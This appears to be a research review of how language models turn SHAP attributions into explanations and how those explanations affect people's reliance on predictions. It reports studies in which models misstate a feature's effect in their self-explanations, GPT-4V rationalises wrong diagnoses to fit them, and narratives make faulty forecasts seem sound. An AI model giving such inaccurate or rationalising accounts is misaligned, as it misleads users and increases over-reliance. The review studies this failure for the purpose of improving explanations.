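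In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) explain recommendations by putting the features with the largest SHAP scores into a language model's prompt. They report that these explanations are more faithful than those from earlier systems, which imitate customer reviews and produce sentences such as "the pool is nice". *FIRE* also differs from those systems in its prompt and its whole approach to explanation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of SHAP. Isolating it would require running *FIRE* with the same language model but without the scores.

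*Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (Cao, Dombe and colleagues, 2026) compared features chosen by language models with features chosen by SHAP, by integrated gradients and at random. The language models, which had no access to the predictors, named three of 28 features as the main evidence on whether a customer would buy an item again. The researchers replaced each set of chosen features with their median values and measured how much worse two trained predictors became at ranking the items in the customer's next basket. The language models' choices did well in some settings but did not consistently match the attribution methods.

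This test has its own weakness, because it measures success at predicting purchases. If a predictor relied on a misleading feature, hiding that feature could improve its ranking, and an explanation that correctly named the feature would then score badly. Cao and colleagues accept that they are not measuring complete faithfulness.

*From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) compares SHAP with language-model rationales for automated ratings of teaching quality. In deletion tests, the sentences SHAP selected were substantially more faithful than those in the rationales, while deleting random sentences had almost no effect. Deletion tests favour attribution methods that compute their scores in a similar way, a caveat that also applies to ELLMER's comparison of self-explanations and standard methods. Both this study and Cao and colleagues' compare attributions with a language model's own choices, so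 neither shows how much of the advantage would remain in prose based on the scores.

### Why the answer may depend on whose output is explained

A language model that explains another model without attribution scores can only guess which features that model relied on. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* compared language models' rankings of 18 clinical features with the features' SHAP importance for predicting deaths in intensive care after a brain haemorrhage. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.47, and only the highest was statistically significant, though barely. Medical knowledge may therefore help, but it leaves much of the ranking unexplained.

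Grounding should help most when a predictor relies on something unexpected, as the newsgroup classifier did. Comparisons that use only sensible predictors on familiar subjects tend to underestimate this benefit, so the test cases should include some predictors deliberately given a quirk.

A language model explaining its own answer may have more information to draw on, because the same network produced the answer, but its explanation can still be badly wrong. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), AlMarri and colleagues give examples in which Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B described a feature's effect as positive even though its SHAP values fell sharply as the feature increased. Asking the models for a rationale brought their accounts only modestly closer to SHAP. The paper therefore treats self-explanations as claims to check against SHAP scores computed on the same language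 model.

The alternative to grounding is also stronger for self-explanations than for narratives. G-Tex made some explanations more faithful than those the same model produced without important tokens, but a language model can also list important words itself with little computation. In Wang and Atanasova's experiments, such a list improved explanations almost as much as words from integrated gradients did. A fair test should therefore compare a grounded self-explanation with one revised using the model's own list and another revised using random words.

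## What grounded explanations do for their readers

The homeowner in the energy example could enjoy reading why the model forecasts 196 kWh, come away with a wrong idea of how the model works, and trust its next bad forecast more than before. Experiments with readers therefore have to separate four outcomes:

- Liking: readers find the explanation clear, convincing or trustworthy. Researchers measure this with ratings.
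- Understanding: readers can correctly answer questions about what the model relied on or how it would behave.
- Better decisions: readers are right more often than they would be with the prediction alone.
- Appropriate reliance: readers follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is called over-reliance.

Average accuracy can hide over-reliance. If a model is right 90% of the time, people who follow it blindly will do well on average but accept all of its mistakes.

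### XAIstories

The surveys in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* mostly measure whether readers liked and understood the explanations. Martens and colleagues trained random forests to predict man-of-the-match awards, students' maths results and credit risk. For each case, they gave GPT-4 a description of the data, an explanation of SHAP, the prediction, a note on whether it was correct, and a table of feature values and scores. They asked for a "plausible, fluent story" of at most eight sentences that covered only the most important features and ended with a summary. They used GPT-4's first response each time.

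In one survey, 66 laypeople read narratives and said whether each was a convincing interpretation of the prediction. In another, 36 data scientists did the same, but they could also see the SHAP scores and a chart. The table shows the share of positive answers.

| Statement | Laypeople | Data scientists, for their own use |
|---|---|---|
| The narrative is convincing | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Narratives are easy to interpret | 92.4% | 61.1% |
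| Narratives make me more confident that I understand the prediction | 79.7% | 38.9% |
| I would like to use them | 92.2% | 61.1% |

The 93.2% measures how plausible the narratives seemed to laypeople, who had no SHAP scores to check them against and no other text to compare them with. One published example describes a loan applicant as living in "their own house", but the accompanying table lists the applicant as renting. Five data scientists objected that the narratives contained assumptions that were not necessarily correct.

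A survey about images did include ungrounded explanations. The researchers blurred parts of misclassified pictures, a form of erasure, to find a part whose blurring changed the classifier's answer. They gave GPT-4 the name of that part and a text description of the picture. In a picture of a lighthouse that the classifier had labelled a missile, that part was a cloud, and GPT-4 suggested that the cloud resembled a launch trail. Without this information, it suggested that the lighthouse was shaped like a missile.

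The 82 participants first wrote their own explanations. They then rated the grounded explanations at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases, and the ungrounded ones in 66.8%. Grounding therefore seems to have made the explanations somewhat more convincing, but the researchers tested each figure only against 50% and did not test the difference between the two.

### Tested and self-reported understanding

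The last XAIstories survey tested understanding directly by having 68 laypeople answer four questions about credit decisions, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP chart. The first three questions had correct answers. The fourth asked whether the participant would grant the loan, and the researchers counted how often the answer matched the model's decision.

| Question | Narrative | SHAP chart |
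|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the reasons for the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changes in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The narratives clearly helped with the first question, but that question suited them particularly well because each narrative ended with a summary. The difference was statistically significant on the second question but not on the third. Each question concerned a different applicant, so some of the differences may come from the cases rather than the format. The fourth question cannot show whether narratives improve decisions, because it measured agreement with the model, which can be wrong.

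Other studies ask people whether they feel they understand the model. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) showed 128 people seven charts from methods including SHAP and LIME, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. On a five-point scale, the text raised agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

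Some of the added trust may not have come from the attributions. GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt included an instruction to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy, so one text included the fact that similar heatmaps had raised factory inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a reason to trust the system even for someone who cannot read the heatmap.

Truss and colleagues calculate that perceived understanding accounts for nearly all of the increase in trust. But participants rated their trust and understanding together after each chart, so a good overall impression of the text could have raised both ratings. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure understanding objectively.

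### Conversations about a prediction

A fixed narrative cannot answer follow-up questions. TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets users ask about a model in their own words. As Martens and colleagues describe it, the system matches each question to an explanation method and replies in text, for example with the most important features or a change that would reverse the prediction. Most participants in its user study preferred it to the alternative and performed better with it, according to He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*

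He et al. then tested whether such conversations help people know when to rely on a model. Their 306 participants each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with a prediction from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. A second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP, and three more groups received the same explanations through a chat. Two of the chats were scripted, and one of these also addressed the participant's own reasons. The third used GPT-4 to answer free-form questions.

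| Group | Final accuracy | Wrong first answers corrected when the AI was right | Right first answers kept when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chat about the user's reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 chat | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The groups showed no statistically significant differences in final accuracy. Explanations made people follow the AI more often, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. People who used the GPT-4 chat spent the longest on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 22 for those who saw only the prediction, but they were worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the features that SHAP ranked highest.

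He and colleagues conclude that the language model amplified over-reliance. The GPT-4 group kept significantly fewer right answers than the dashboard group, but did not differ significantly from the scripted chat groups. Each person also saw only about three wrong predictions, because there were ten applications and the system was 70% accurate. The evidence that interactive explanations increase over-reliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that GPT-4 increases it more than a scripted chat does.

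The researchers attribute the result to an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand something after exploring explanations of it. This would also explain why participants who felt they understood the system better tended to over-rely on it more.

### How text changes decisions

Most other experiments on decisions use ungrounded text, so they show how people react to fluent explanations but not what attribution scores add.

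In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 laypeople to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 pictures with and without help from a classifier that was right about ten of them. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar pictures, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the same people's unaided judgements.

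| Help from the AI | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With GPT-4V's text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The text increased both the gains from correct predictions and the losses from wrong ones. It had the best overall result because the classifier was right five times out of six, although the overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate classifier, the text would do worse than the prediction alone when accuracy fell below about 58%.

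When GPT-4V explained wrong predictions, it tended to interpret ambiguous features of the picture to fit the prediction. It rarely invented features. In one case, it supported a false diagnosis of melanoma by pointing out that the two halves of an unusual mole did not match. Xu and colleagues also found that laypeople tended to trust the explanations even when dermatologists had rated them as poor.

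*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports a similar pattern for tabular data. 320 people predicted incomes or school results with the help of GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. They saw its prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often, and in some conditions the increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people noticed the exaggerated language.

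Explanations do not always increase over-reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overruled wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, but the difference was not significant. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

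The effect of an explanation's format may depend on the reader. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compares text explanations with bar charts. People without experience of AI switched to a wrong suggestion in 73.3% of cases when they read a text explanation. Among people with experience, the figure was 36.9% for text and 59.0% for bar charts. Narratives aimed at laypeople may therefore be riskiest for those readers.

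### Experiments with doctors

Some clinical studies of grounded explanations collect only opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports in which a language model explained SHAP scores for heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey did not test whether the cardiologists would notice a wrong prediction. Eight of the cardiovascular professionals interviewed in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* wanted several types of explanation rather than one fixed type. Most considered SHAP suitable for a quick overview but wanted counterfactuals when a prediction seemed uncertain.

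Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the skin disease in a picture. Without help, the doctors listed the correct disease first in 11.5% of cases. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 points and GPT-4V's text raised it by 17.7, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant.

Wrong predictions barely affected the doctors' accuracy, which the researchers attribute to medical expertise. However, the doctors were right in about one case in nine, so wrong predictions could not lower their accuracy much. Better evidence for the role of expertise is that 320 medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. One benefit of the text was that the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI.

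The strongest evidence that explanations can help comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked unaided, and others received GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists with step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short answer.

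Some of the 7.2 points may come from more accurate diagnoses rather than from the explanations. GPT-4 generated each format with a different prompt, and its diagnosis was right in 80% of cases with the step-by-step prompt and 75% with the short one. To isolate the effect of the explanation, researchers would need to give both groups the same diagnoses. After the researchers adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds, the difference between the two formats was 7.0 points and no longer statistically significant.

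These radiologists could compare each step with the images and their own knowledge, but a bank customer reading a narrative about a credit model usually has no independent way to check it.

### Quality Without Usefulness

In a follow-up, *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether the kind of energy narratives rated highly in the earlier factorial study improve performance on five tasks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the narratives and also took the place of human readers, making 2,730 judgements in total.

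The forecasts came from an XGBoost model and covered 60 weeks. In the comparisons below, the judges always had the input features and SHAP scores, so the experiments tested what the prose added.

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, with a narrative for the right week | 45.0% | 47.9% |
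| Same task, with a narrative for a different week | 45.0% | 45.8% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after seeing five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast from normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from abnormal inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the task with worked examples, only the examples included narratives. The second and third rows belong to one task, and the last two belong to another.

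None of the narratives significantly improved accuracy, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a moderate benefit on several tasks. Estimating a forecast's error was also a poor test of the narratives, because SHAP scores contain little information about that error.

A more basic limitation is that the judges could read the SHAP table themselves and may have gained nothing from a paraphrase, whereas narratives are meant for people who cannot read the table. The results therefore do not contradict the XAIstories survey, in which people answered some questions better with a narrative than with a chart.

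Lukassen and colleagues conclude that confidence depends on the presence of text, not its content. On a five-point scale, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one written for a different week. The difference between the two narratives was not significant, but the increase from no narrative to the wrong one also fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). In the first task, SHAP scores and the model's error statistics raised confidence from 3.33 to 3.81, and adding a narrative raised it only to 3.92.

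The result for abnormal inputs is clearer. The researchers made the household's past electricity use far too low for cold weeks and far too high for warm ones, then reran the forecasting model and SHAP. The judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without a narrative and 15% with one. The narratives accurately described the new SHAP scores but made the forecasts seem sensible. For example, a narrator could correctly report that low use last week lowered a January forecast without mentioning that such low use in January was suspicious.

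This drop was statistically significant. Human readers might do better, since many would notice an absurd figure for their own home, or worse, since fluent prose might reassure them more easily. Repeating the test with people would be especially useful because it covers the situation where an explanation matters most.

### Warnings, uncertainty and committing first

Lukassen and colleagues suggest checking whether an input lies within the range of the training data and displaying any warning before the narrative. Unlike the narrator, this check does not have to make the forecast sound coherent. For the altered January forecast, it could display a line such as "Last week's use is far below anything in the model's winter training data." The researchers did not test this remedy, and the closest evidence concerns general disclaimers. According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative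 LLM Explanations*, a 2025 study by Bo and colleagues found that a permanent disclaimer tended to improve appropriate reliance on language models. A general disclaimer cannot indicate which answer is doubtful, so a warning tied to the input might help more.

Some direct evidence supports showing people a model's uncertainty. The same paper cites a 2024 experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw a classifier's uncertainty as well as its prediction. But uncertainty estimates help only if they are higher when the model is wrong, and people may still ignore them. In the skin cancer experiment, laypeople who saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence still lost 14.6 points of accuracy when the classifier was wrong.

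Putting the uncertainty into words may not add much. Sun describes a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people saw an AI system's verdict with a numerical uncertainty. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, and others an explanation of the uncertainty. Participants found the underlying evidence most useful, whether or not the advice was correct. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which covers the same two kinds of explanation, found that people given either kind followed wrong advice no more often than people given none. The explanations quoted relevant parts of the evidence, which may have made flaws easier to notice. The equivalent for a narrative about a tabular prediction would be to show the input values and SHAP scores beside the text.

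Another remedy is to ask readers for their own judgement before they see the prediction. Xu and colleagues tested both orders. The share of people who never gave a correct answer on a picture the AI got wrong was higher when the AI's advice came first, by 8.4 percentage points among laypeople (not statistically significant) and by 19 points among doctors who read GPT-4V's text. Final accuracy was the same for both orders. The comparison is imperfect because people who saw the advice first could no longer see it when they made their final decision, while the others could.

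A loan experiment by He and colleagues suggests that committing to an answer before seeing the AI's prediction is not enough to prevent over-reliance. All participants first had to give an answer, rate their confidence and name the three features that mattered most to them. Those who then used the GPT-4 chat still abandoned, on average, 89% of their correct answers when the AI wrongly disagreed. Committing first may still have reduced over-reliance, since the experiment had no group that saw the prediction first for comparison.
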